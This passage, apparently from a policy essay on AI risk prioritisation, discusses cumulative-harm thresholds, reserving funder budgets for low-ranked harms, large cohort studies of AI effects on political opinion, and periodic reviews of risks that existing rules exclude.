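However, totals grow with the number of users, so any product that a billion people use would exceed a fixed limit, even if each user lost a dollar a year and gained a hundred dollars. The company would have to subtract the benefits or compare its product with the alternatives, and it would have a motive to favor itself in the calculation. It would also have to measure lost trust and lost money on the same scale. Kasirzadeh suggests that a threshold for accumulated social harm would need expert judgment, evidence of past trends and regular updating, but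 doesn't propose a figure.

Funders could instead reserve part of a budget for harms that rank badly under their usual rules. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, gives a reason to consider this. Funding projects in ranked order until the money runs out may not produce the best combination, because the benefits of different projects may be related. Suppose two tests for deceptive models would each do 10 units of good alone, but only 12 together because they catch mostly the same faults. A study of a chatbot's slant would do 6. A funder who can pay for two projects and follows the ranking would choose both tests and get 12 units. Choosing one test and the study would give 16.

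Coefficient Giving could pay for 50 studies at $200,000 each with about one per cent of what it expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Investigating them at 40 hours each, as in the earlier example, would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of one grantmaker's time, which is a lot when so few people do the job. A reserved budget can also attract weak proposals, since applicants know that the money must be spent. A funder could limit this by letting unspent money return to the main budget. The strategy on AI character that Coefficient Giving is developing would be a natural place to try a reserved budget.

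Researchers could also follow large groups of people for years and compare those who use different AI systems. This would capture harms that incident databases miss, but detecting slight effects requires very large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point in an evenly divided vote, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups. For a tenth of a point, they would need nearly four million in each.

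Only AI companies have that many users to compare. They could give different versions of a model to randomly chosen users and survey them later, but people may reasonably object to a company tracking their political opinions. An outside body could hold the survey answers so that the company saw only the totals. The comparison would also become harder over time, because once nearly everyone uses similar AI systems, no unaffected group will remain.

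The remedy that takes the least work is a regular review of what the rules exclude. The AI Incident Database already keeps a separate record of its "issues", and companies and funders could do the same with the risks and proposals they reject. They would record which rule excluded each one, who else is working on it and what evidence would change the decision. OpenAI, for instance, could say which of its five tests persuasion failed. Such a review might take a few people a few weeks a year. It would achieve little if the people who wrote the rules were the only reviewers, so at least some should come from outside the organization and be free to publish their disagreements.
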